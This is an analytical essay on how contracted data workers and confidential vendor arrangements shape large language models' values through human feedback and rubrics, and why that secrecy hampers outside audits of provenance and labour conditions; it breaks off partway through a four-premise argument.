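# Confidentiality in AI data work and its effect on outside audits

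## How people train AI models and who employs them

AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build chatbots and other systems partly from examples that paid people write, rank or check. Most of these data workers have a contract with another company, a vendor, which sells their work to the developer. The contract often forbids them to talk about the job, and many never learn which developer they are working for. This confidentiality is a problem for outside audits, which are done by someone independent of the developer. Every example reflects somebody's judgement about what a good answer looks like, and an auditor may be unable to find out who made that judgement.

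A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is trained in two broad phases. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. Nobody has to label this text by hand. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous ones. To teach it to do both, the developer begins post-training by fitting the model to sample conversations with good answers. In the next step, called reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the developer rewards the better ones. Human labour enters mainly in post-training, as explained in *Humans in the AI loop* by the British privacy charity Privacy International.

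Models now generate a good deal of post-training data, which reduces the human share but doesn't eliminate it. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a Reboot essay by someone who trains models for a living, describes synthetic data as a family tree with human work at the root.

### The kinds of data work

The most direct kind of training work is writing the answers that a model should give. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, follows a former journalist, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who took such a job through Mercor, a San Francisco vendor. Katya joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of what made it ideal, and a single task could take hours.

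In a preference comparison, a data worker reads a prompt and two model answers and marks the better one, which is quicker than writing an answer. On some projects, workers instead score a single conversation. A screenwriter's account, *I Work in Hollywood*, describes grading a chatbot's replies from 1 to 5 according to a "bible" of rules and then writing a justification. The prompts were often intimate, from people asking whether their feelings were justified or whether they were lovable. On her second Mercor project, Katya likewise scored real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of them were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

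According to the same feature, ratings of this sort produced chatbots that sounded clever but were still unreliable. Software was the exception, because a computer can check code automatically, for instance by compiling it. Legal briefs have no such test, so developers now pay professionals to write rubrics, which are itemised lists of what a good piece of work must contain. For example, a rubric for a company valuation might give four points for the right discount rate, three for spotting a pending lawsuit and three for a clear recommendation. A memo that misses only the lawsuit earns seven points out of ten, and training can use 0.7 as the reward. A human or machine grader can apply the same rubric to thousands of answers, so an hour of an accountant's work affects much more training than a single comparison would. Anything the accountant overlooks can also affect all of those grades.

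Agents, models that carry out long jobs with software tools, also need tasks to practise on. People write each task, prepare the files that the agent will find and define what counts as finished. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*). A problem that the model already solves has little training value, and the Reboot essay describes how a worker can spend an hour looking for one it can't solve without finding any.

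Other data workers test chatbots after release, according to Silva in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a March 2026 report from the Dutch research centre SOMO. They check that the answers are accurate and that the system gives no instructions for violence or self-harm. A tester may spend a shift posing as a malicious user and recording any harmful answers the chatbot gives.

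Content moderators view or read violent and sexual material and label it, so that a developer can keep it out of the training data or build a filter that recognises it. Privacy International cites an open letter from May 2024 in which 97 data workers and moderators in Nairobi described watching murders, beheadings and child abuse, often for more than eight hours a day and for less than $2 an hour. Their work included labelling images and text for tools like ChatGPT. A moderator's label depends on where someone drew the line between, say, a news photograph and gore.

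### One comparison, from guidelines to training set

The path of a single preference comparison shows how many people have a hand in it. Suppose a user describes a father's violent changes of mood and asks what is wrong with him. One model answer declares that the father has bipolar disorder. The other says that moods like these have several possible causes and suggests how to bring up a visit to a doctor. (The screenwriter remembers chatbot replies that handed out diagnoses of just this kind.)

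A guideline author, usually someone at the developer, first writes the guidelines that tell data workers how to judge or write an answer. These might include a rule against diagnosing people who are not present. The developer's data team then picks a prompt, generates two answers and sends the pair to a vendor with the guidelines.

A manager at the vendor sets up the project by recruiting people, setting the pay, and writing training material and perhaps an entry test. The manager also answers questions that the guidelines leave open, such as whether "he sounds depressed" is a diagnosis. These answers become part of the instructions in practice, even if the manager never adds them to the document.

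Then the worker reads both answers, picks the cautious one and writes a sentence or two explaining why. A reviewer, usually another of the vendor's contractors, checks the choice and can approve it, send it back or overrule it. In the screenwriter's account, excerpted by Longreads, contractors queued in a Zoom call that ran around the clock to talk a task through with a reviewer. Katya's work also went to people at later stages, whom she did not know.

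The finished batch goes back to the developer's data team. They might spot-check it, measure how often different workers agree on the same pair of answers, and throw out anything that looks careless. The record kept for each pair may contain only the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the winning one.

The judgement behind a training example comes from several people. The guideline author made the rule, the manager interpreted it, the worker applied it, the reviewer let the choice stand and the data team decided to keep it. A row with a prompt and two answers does not record these steps. The justification, the worker's identity and the version of the guidelines may survive in a database, but training can do without them. Some projects skip the review, and in some the developer is much more directly involved in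 the worker's job. A Kenyan data worker told Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, that she worked in Meta's own software although her employer was Sama, a vendor with offices in Nairobi.

### Three types of vendor

Sama is an outsourcing firm, a vendor that employs or contracts workers and manages them itself. The industry calls this business process outsourcing, or BPO. Such a firm has supervisors, shifts and often a building. The worker whom Arends interviewed under the name Grace clocked in at ten at night with a fingerprint or similar check and left at six in the morning.

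Crowdwork platforms offer tasks online, without set shifts, to people who sign up as independent contractors. Workers typically earn a fee per task, sometimes only if the client accepts the result. Amazon opened one of the first large platforms, Mechanical Turk, in 2005. Others include Clickworker and Outlier, which belongs to the vendor Scale AI.

The newest type is the marketplace for experts. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) compares these companies' pitch to Uber, with bankers, lawyers and doctors in place of drivers. Mercor, Surge AI and Turing are mentioned most often. An AI system interviews Mercor applicants about their field, and Katya also had to agree to a background check and to monitoring software on her computer. The experts are usually paid by the hour, but they are legally contractors like other crowdworkers, and SOMO puts Mercor in the same category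 as Clickworker. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. The screenwriter worked on seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026.

Developers buy data work from many vendors at once. SOMO counted at least 30 intermediaries supplying Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The count relies on public information, so the true number is probably higher. Using the business database Crunchbase, SOMO found almost 500 firms active in the trade.

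### The market in late 2026

Mercor's growth is the best indication of where the money is going. The company announced in November 2026 that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. Its co-chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $2 billion in June. The investor research firm Sacra puts actual revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, which includes the money that went to contractors.

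The contractors' share is about two thirds, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report on a Mercor financial document. The same document shows that about 91% of revenue comes from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Sacra puts the half-year's revenue about 70% above the total for all of 2025, while the Chinese summary puts it 70% above the same half of 2025. Sacra's version fits better with its other figures, since Mercor was bringing in only $34.6 million a year at the end of 2024 and could hardly have earned some $360 million in the first half of 2025.

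Other vendors are large too. Sacra estimates that Surge AI reached $1.2 billion in annualised revenue in 2024, mostly from about a dozen AI labs. Surge was valued at $25 billion in 2025 and Turing at $2.2 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Snorkel AI raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September 2026, according to Deutscher's *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (2026). Arends cites a forecast that puts the entire global market at $1.2 billion in 2024, the same as Sacra's estimate for Surge alone. Either the forecasters define data labelling much more narrowly or they overlooked expert work.

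Nobody has a reliable count of the workers. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes more than five million experts in Mercor's network "getting paid" to train models. Mercor has also said that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates, according to beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. Sacra reports that Surge has roughly 50,000 contractors and 130 full-time employees who run the company.

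The five million and 30,000 figures count different things. Two thirds of Mercor's half-year revenue is about $410 million, which comes to about $80 each over six months for five million people, or more than $13,000 each for 30,000. The larger amount sounds like pay for a real part-time job, while the smaller one implies that the five million must be largely people who have registered but work rarely or not at all. The 30,000 figure is the relevant one for an auditor, though it doesn't show how many people worked on any particular model.

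Pay varies even more than the headcounts. Grace earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings a month before tax, about $230, or roughly $1.30 an hour if she worked 22 eight-hour shifts. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's listings in January 2026 ran from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts, and that the company put the average at $86. By October, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Advertised rates don't show what workers earn in a year, especially since projects can end suddenly.

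Spending has clearly shifted towards professionals. When developers mainly needed people to outline pedestrians in photographs or flag obscene text, they looked for cheap labour in bulk. Now they also want professional judgment, such as a tax lawyer's sense of what a sound memo leaves out. The older kind of work continues. Sama still employed more than 1,000 people in Nairobi whom it made redundant in April 2026, after Meta ended its contract there. But the shift changes what an outsider would want to know. People seldom disagree about whether a photograph contains a bicycle, but two lawyers may well disagree about how blunt an answer to a frightened client should be, and a model will differ depending on which of them it learns from.

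Katya could have told an auditor a good deal about the criteria she wrote, but not whose model they were for, because her managers only ever referred to "the client". The client may have known her only as a number in a vendor's spreadsheet. Such gaps can make it hard for an outsider to find out whose judgement went into a model.

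## What it means to shape a model's values

A model's values are its stable tendencies to treat things as good, acceptable or forbidden, and they show in its behaviour. A chatbot that regularly declines to diagnose absent relatives has a value in this limited sense, regardless of its internal workings. The claim that data workers "shape" such values is vague, because people can affect the same tendency by doing quite different jobs. The earlier example of the user with the moody father is enough to distinguish four of these jobs. One answer declared that the father has bipolar disorder, and the other suggested a visit to a doctor.

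### Four kinds of shaping

Writing the guidelines has the widest reach, since a single rule, such as one against diagnosing absent people, can settle thousands of comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the researchers behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, hired about 40 contractors and wrote their instructions. The researchers accepted that the model would therefore reflect their own preferences as well as the contractors'.

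Someone then has to interpret the guidelines, often a vendor's manager. Ouyang and colleagues did this themselves and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that the principles people enforce can end up quite different from the ones they wrote down.

Workers use their own judgement when the guidelines don't cover a case or when two rules conflict. The blunt answer about the father may look more helpful and the cautious one safer, and an instruction to prefer "helpful and harmless" answers doesn't rank the two. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much discretion this leaves. They took two public sets of human comparisons, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o check each pair of answers against 21 principles, one at a time. The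 principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. In the rest they either agreed or favoured neither answer. Even where the principles agreed on an answer, the workers had picked the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the PKU data.

Buyl and colleagues call those choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. They picked the 21 principles from a separate project, and GPT-4o gave the verdict on each one. The 28.9% therefore measures how far the workers were from GPT-4o's reading of another project's list. The conflicts are harder to dismiss, because with any realistic list of values, a fair number of pairs will depend on which value the worker puts first.

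Some developers have left that choice open on purpose. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, contrasts this with OpenAI's closer control. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on such judgements.)

Somebody also chooses which judgements to keep, and that person may never read the answers being judged. The choice can begin before any rating is done. According to Coyne, OpenAI screened applicants for work on InstructGPT partly on how often they agreed with its researchers, with 75% as a soft cut-off. Judgements can also be filtered after they are collected. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) removed the least consistent raters from existing data, which flipped the majority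 verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

### Influence, authorship and responsibility

All these people influence the model, in that it would behave at least slightly differently if they had judged differently. Authoring a standard also requires deciding what it contains and intending the model to follow it. A worker who clicks on the cautious answer because a rule requires it influences the model but didn't author the rule. A worker who clicks on it because the blunt answer feels cruel comes closer to authorship, but may still have no idea that the click will become a general habit of the model.

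Responsibility is about who has to answer for the result. The developer picks the vendor, approves the guidelines, sets the filter and releases the model, so it can be responsible for a judgement that nobody on its staff has read. Whether it can share that responsibility depends on what it hired the workers to do. Coyne distinguishes three possibilities:

- **Extension.** Workers apply the designers' own views to cases that the designers have no time for. The designers can overrule them freely, and they keep the responsibility.
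- **Evidence.** Workers know something that the designers don't, such as whether a drug dose is correct or whether a community finds a word offensive. The designers then have a reason to defer to them.
- **Authority.** Workers stand in for the public, a bit like a jury. Their verdict counts because of who they are, which only makes sense if the developer chose them at random or as a representative sample.

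A developer that deferred to doctors about dosages has a partial defence if the doctors were wrong, but not if it dropped every doctor who disagreed with its staff. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises its raters' independent judgement while keeping control of the outcome, so that blame appears to move away from it. Outsiders can't detect this unless they know how the company selected and corrected its workers.

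### How a pool's choices become a reward

Training on comparisons usually involves a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The developer fits it to the workers' choices and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The link between choices and scores is normally the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons:

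P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, and equal scores give 50%. Solving the formula for the gap that fits an observed preference P gives rA − rB = ln(P/(1 − P)).

Suppose A is the cautious answer about the father and B is the blunt one. To use invented numbers, workers in pool 1 choose the cautious answer 70% of the time, and workers in pool 2 choose it 40% of the time. If 60% of the judgements come from pool 1 and 40% from pool 2, the cautious answer wins 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58% of comparisons, and the reward gap is ln(0.58/0.42), or about +0.32. With a 20/80 mix, the cautious answer wins only 46%, and the gap becomes −0.16. The reward model then scores the blunt answer higher, although no worker has changed their mind and the guidelines are the same. This happens whenever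 pool 1 supplies less than a third of the judgements.

The next stage of training can enlarge these small gaps. In Ouyang and colleagues' method, the chatbot is trained to maximize the reward minus a penalty, scaled by a number β, for drifting from its starting point. In the simplest version, the optimum multiplies the chatbot's initial odds of giving the cautious answer over the blunt one by exp(gap/β). If β = 0.1 and the chatbot starts out giving the two answers equally often, the 60/40 mix leads to the cautious answer about 96% of the time, and the 20/80 mix about 17%. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, but a modest majority among workers can still lead the model to give one answer almost every time.

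The same 58% can also come about in other ways. Each row below starts from 1,000 judgements of this sort of pair.

| What the developer did | Cautious answer wins | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Used a 20/80 mix of pools 1 and 2 | 46% | −0.16 |
| Hired a 60/40 mix instead | 58% | +0.32 |
| Kept the 20/80 mix but added a rule against diagnosis, which some workers followed | 58% | +0.32 |
| Kept the 20/80 mix and the old rules, but discarded 207 of the 540 votes for the blunt answer as careless | 58% | +0.32 |

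The three 58% rows produce the same reward gap, so someone who tests only the finished chatbot can't tell whether new people, a new rule or a filter made it cautious.

The comparisons themselves don't help much because they record neither the reason for a choice nor its strength, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes. Often there isn't even a percentage to look up. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one contractor's label each, to save money, so a figure like 58% exists only implicitly, when the reward model fits many similar pairs.

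### Evidence that workers' backgrounds matter

The example assumes that pools of workers differ. InstructGPT is an old case, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis which found that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were after 2022. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. This could mean that every pair of answers split the workers about 84 to 16, or that they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. The choice of workers could matter much more in the second case, but we can't tell from the agreement rate alone which case is true.

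The same researchers found some evidence that individual workers are interchangeable. They hired a separate group who had contributed no training data and had taken no screening test. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and liked InstructGPT about as much as the original contractors did. The researchers also divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the contractors whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out only slightly less well, at 69.6%. But the new group came from the same vendors, and the original contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, so these results don't show what would happen with a very different workforce.

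*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares how different groups of people rate chatbot answers. The 1,095 participants, in the United States and Germany, each rated five answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, for 27,375 ratings in all. People who saw the same answer gave different ratings in 85.3% of cases. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did.

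The researchers then trained separate copies of seven open models on the ratings of different groups. Answers from copies trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than answers from copies trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by about 5 points. Both effects are real but not large. Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal, so a worker's gender or politics does not predict any single rating well. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and its scores matched those of human experts 85% of the time.

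How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating reduced the toxicity score by 0.242, while training on the majority verdict reduced it by only 0.158. That difference is more than twice the one between women's and men's ratings. When they kept only the answers on which all raters agreed, the reduction fell to 0.039. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, though part of the effect may come from the amount of data, since unanimous answers made up only about 15% of the total. Either way, whoever decides how to combine the ratings has a good deal of power over the result. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the more general point that pooling judgements determines which interpretations a model can learn from.

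Surveys of finished models are consistent with this account but can't confirm it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises 2023 work by Santurkar and colleagues, who found that models trained with human feedback moved towards the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people and away from those of older and religious people. It also describes a 2025 survey of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied far more than the language models' answers. The workers, the guidelines or the pretraining text may have caused such patterns.

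### The "delve" case

The word "delve" became famous as a supposed trace of the workers. It was one of several words that spread quickly through scientific writing after ChatGPT's release. In the abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, "delves" went from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words between 2020 and 2024. In April 2024, the Guardian journalist Alex Hern suggested that the workers had taught ChatGPT their own vocabulary, since companies had outsourced the rating of answers to Africa and "delve" is more common in Nigerian English.

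Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had spiked in this way and that ChatGPT overused. They looked for them in the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from different varieties of English, and found no sign that any one variety used them especially often. This is weak evidence against the Nigerian explanation. Most varieties in the corpus have only about a million words, and all forms of "delve" together occurred about once per million words in PubMed abstracts from 2020. A sample of that size could easily miss a real difference in the use of such a rare word.

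They also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with and one without fine-tuning and human feedback. ChatGPT's abstracts were much more predictable than human ones to the tuned version, but about equally predictable to the untuned version. That points to something in the later stages of training. An experiment with 201 participants in India was inconclusive. Overall, participants showed no significant preference for abstracts containing the 21 words and tended to reject those with "delve" in the first sentence. Some may already have known the word as a sign of AI writing.

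In a better-designed follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Llama 3.2, from before and after human feedback, continue thousands of PubMed abstracts. They listed the words that the later version used more, such as "nuanced", which was more than 80 times as frequent. They then made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one containing many of the listed words and the other few. To approximate the likely workforce, they recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 choices, of which 52.4% favored the abstract with more of the listed words.

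That preference is tiny, but it may be enough. It corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10 in the Bradley-Terry formula, and with β = 0.1, as before, training could multiply the odds of the wordier version by 2.6. So the experiment makes it plausible that human feedback causes some overuse of words. It doesn't show that African English is responsible, because it had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, where people might have chosen the same way. The researchers had also removed every abstract containing "delve" or the other best-known AI words, because people had become suspicious of them. Juzek and Ward leave several explanations open, including dialect, the youth of typical raters and the task itself, since people skimming an unfamiliar text may take fancy words as a sign of quality.

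If the cause is haste, the pay and deadlines matter more than the workers' nationality, and workers in Ohio would have produced the same result. To settle the question, someone would need to know who rated the answers, how fast they worked and what was in their guidelines. If the raters did put these words into ChatGPT, whatever the reason, they influenced its wording without meaning to, and presumably nobody at OpenAI intended it either.

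### Published rules and AI feedback

This section may overstate how much data workers matter in 2026. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution for its model Claude, so anyone can read how the companies want their models to behave. Developers can also replace human raters with AI feedback, in which a model compares the answers. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, the model judges answers against written principles, so crowdworkers' preferences don't enter at that step. According to Coyne, initial studies found that AI feedback does about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better.

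Synthetic data is also far cheaper. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimated that a human comparison costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one about a cent. They trained three open models on each kind of data with equal budgets. At every budget where they tried both, up to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well. Human data overtook it on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. Human data never caught up on summarising. Together with the finding that InstructGPT's raters were largely interchangeable, these results seem to show that the developer's document mostly determines a model's values and the individual worker hardly matters.

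A single worker's influence shrinks as the pool of workers grows. If 40 people contribute equally, replacing one who always picks the cautious answer with one who never does changes the share of cautious answers by 2.5 percentage points. In a pool of 400, the same replacement changes it by a quarter of a point. But the composition of the pool can still matter, because a vendor that recruits in one country, or drops everyone who disagrees with the developer's staff, makes many such replacements in the same direction.

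AI feedback doesn't remove the need for judgement either. In an earlier account of Claude's constitution, which Buyl and colleagues quote, Anthropic explained that the model draws one principle at a time when it compares two answers. If three out of four relevant principles favour the cautious answer and each is equally likely to be drawn, the cautious answer will win about three times in four. The number of principles on each side therefore has some effect on the result, whether or not anybody intended that. Buyl and colleagues also worked out how different judges rank the 21 principles. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet put more than a third of all pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human raters of Anthropic's data. Two reward models that the team trained on those raters' choices did so for only 14% and 21%. These are old models and GPT-4o again interpreted the principles, but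 a developer that switches from human to AI judges probably changes the priorities as well as the cost. The AI judge got its priorities from its own training, which may well have included human ratings.

The cost comparison has limits too. Banerjee and colleagues used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters and had another AI model judge which answers were better. They measured helpfulness and the quality of summaries, which shows little about how a model treats a frightened user. The benefit of synthetic data levelled off after a few hundred dollars, whereas human data on helpfulness kept improving the models as the budget grew.

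Public evidence suggests that developers rely less on human data than they used to but still need it, though it doesn't show how much they use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that synthetic data is making post-training less labour-intensive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) also reports that developers now often generate training data from specifications or constitutions, but maintains that human feedback still plays "a central role". Mercor's revenue supports this, since developers would be unlikely to pay so much for work that a model could do for almost nothing.

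The shift from simple comparisons towards rubrics also makes some workers more important. A rubric is in effect a set of guidelines for a machine grader, so the professional who writes one does a job that the developer's staff mainly used to do. A constitution that requires both honesty and kindness doesn't specify how many points each should get, so the rubric's writer has to decide.

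## What an outside audit needs to see

An auditor who wants to know how a rubric's writer weighed honesty against kindness has to see the rubric and have some way to check that the developer trained its model with that version. Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can get the evidence an audit needs and verify it. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) ties its definition of auditability to "concrete audit questions", which is sensible because the same model can be easy to audit on one question and nearly impossible to audit on another. For example, anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot diagnoses absent relatives, but hardly anyone can check who decided that it shouldn't.

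Auditability also differs from openness to the public. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish it from transparency, which is how much information is available, and from explainability, which is whether people can understand how a system reaches its decisions. A developer that publishes nothing could still be quite auditable if it opened its files to an independent examiner under a strict confidentiality agreement. Publishing a long constitution may not make a developer easy to audit, because outsiders may have no way to tell how closely its training followed the document.

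Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say that an audit should verify a company's claims and evaluate its practices against a standard. A lack of evidence can prevent either. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proposes a separate verdict, "undecidable", for claims that can't be settled for this reason. The paper deals with claims about what AI agents did, but the verdict suits data work too. If a developer says that doctors wrote its rules on mental illness, and no record shows who wrote them, the claim is undecidable rather than false, because it may still be true.

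### Three different audits

People use "AI audit" for at least three kinds of examination. A behaviour audit examines what a model does. A provenance audit examines where the model's values came from, including who wrote the guidelines, who judged the answers and who chose which judgements to keep. A labour audit examines how developers and vendors treat the people who do this work.

An audit of how a chatbot was built can reach a completely different result from an audit of how it behaves. A chatbot may treat frightened users gently even if the people who trained it earned less than $2 an hour, and one trained by well-paid workers may still flatter everyone. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, note that few existing resources for evaluating AI cover both how a system is built and its outcomes.

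A behaviour audit mainly requires access to the model, a standard to compare its behaviour with, and enough time. The other two kinds of audit depend on records, and no single organisation is likely to hold all of them.

| Audit | Question | Record needed | Likely holder | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Which rules did workers apply? | Every dated version of the guidelines, plus managers' answers to workers' questions | Developer for the guidelines, vendor for the answers | Developers may treat guidelines as trade secrets, and the answers may exist only in old chat messages |
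| Provenance | Who made the judgements? | Make-up of the worker pool (countries, languages, qualifications) and each group's share of the judgements | Vendor | The developer may know workers only as ID numbers, and the vendor has to protect their privacy |
| Provenance | How much did workers disagree? | Individual judgements, before anyone combined them, and the disagreement rates | Developer's data team | Many pairs of answers have only one judgement |
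| Provenance | Whose judgements did somebody discard? | Rejected work with the reasons, and results of entry tests | Vendor and developer | Neither needs rejected work for training, so they may delete it |
| Labour | Who was responsible for the workers? | Contracts linking developer, vendor, subcontractors and workers | Each party, for its own contracts | Confidentiality clauses, and no one party with the full set |
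| Labour | What did workers earn per hour? | Payments and a log of all working time, paid and unpaid | Vendor, and partly the workers | Platforms that pay by the task may not log unpaid time |
| Labour | Did workers lose pay over rejected work? | Rejected work matched with payments and appeals | Vendor | Workers who lose their account may lose their history too |
| Labour | Did the work harm anyone? | Hours spent on disturbing material, complaints, support offered | Vendor | Medical privacy, and workers' fear of losing the job |

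To show what workers earn per hour, these records need to include unpaid time as well as payments and logged time. Suppose a platform pays $5 for a task and logs 15 minutes of work on it, which comes to $20 an hour. If workers also spend 10 unpaid minutes per task reading new guidelines and waiting, the real rate is $12 an hour. An auditor who sees only the payments can't calculate either rate.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that questioning the model also can't reveal whether a developer reported its workers' pay correctly. They suggest that checks may have to start with a complaint from a worker or vendor who knows that a report is wrong, which requires people who feel free to complain. Verma and colleagues list poor labelling practices, especially in data from outside vendors, among the things that auditors can't oversee when documentation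 is bad.

An auditor can usually answer the provenance questions from the make-up of the worker pool, without workers' names. But a vendor can misreport its pool. The auditor can check the vendor's account by interviewing a few dozen workers chosen at random, but only if somebody can still identify and reach them.

### Levels of access

How much an auditor can learn depends on what the developer lets the auditor see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

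- **Black-box access** lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs. The auditor could describe the father with violent moods in 500 different ways and count the diagnoses.
- **Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. The auditor could then see that "bipolar" was a close second choice in answers that never mention it.
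- **White-box access** opens up the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the internal activity behind each answer. The auditor can also train the model further, to see whether a hidden ability comes back.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers information about how the developer built and used the model, such as its methods, documentation, training data and internal test results.

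A kind of access on this list does not always include those above it. An auditor could have all of a model's weights and still know nothing about the people who trained it. The auditor could not tell from the weights whether new workers, a new rule or a filter had made a chatbot cautious. Finding that out requires outside-the-box access. In an example close to data work, Casper and colleagues note that an auditor who learns that a system's human-generated data came from an unrepresentative group has a clue about which social biases to look for.

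Newer proposals describe access in more detail, but most of them address other risks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels, AL1 to AL3. At AL1, evaluators can query the model, and they learn which behaviour the developer intended and which subjects its fine-tuning covered. AL2 adds limited access to the model's internals, along with figures on how much potentially dangerous material the training data contained. Evaluators receive information about the developer's human data contractors only at AL3, together with the rules for filtering data.

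Charnock and colleagues match these levels to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. In their reading, AL1 corresponds to current best practice and AL3 to "more innovative" arrangements. This puts information about data workers in the category furthest from what evaluators normally get. That placement makes sense for their purpose, since a list of contractors is little help in judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but it makes less sense for an audit of values.

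Outside evaluators also have little time. The Code calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. That may be enough time to send a lot of prompts, but not to trace guidelines through several vendors in different countries.

Charnock and colleagues also describe AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess whatever characteristics they are examining. An evaluator examining only behaviour would therefore have little claim to guidelines or pay records.

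Brundage and colleagues go further and propose four assurance levels, based on how much an auditor has to take on trust. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They want auditors to see training processes and governance records and to interview staff, but they limit the audit to four types of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. An auditor could perhaps ask for guidelines while investigating unintended behaviour, but pay and working conditions don't fit any of the four types. This scope is narrower than in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which listed the sources of labour among the things auditors could check.

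Governments have also focused mostly on capabilities. NAAIMES (2026), a network of the European Union and nine countries, including Kenya, published best-practice guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. The network's stated aim is to develop shared ways of measuring what advanced AI can do.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have reportedly agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). If those auditors follow the proposals above, they will examine models, safeguards and company procedures, but may never ask who rated the answers.

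### The argument in four premises

The argument that secrecy about data work undermines outside audits can take this form:

1. Data workers and their instructions help shape a model's values.
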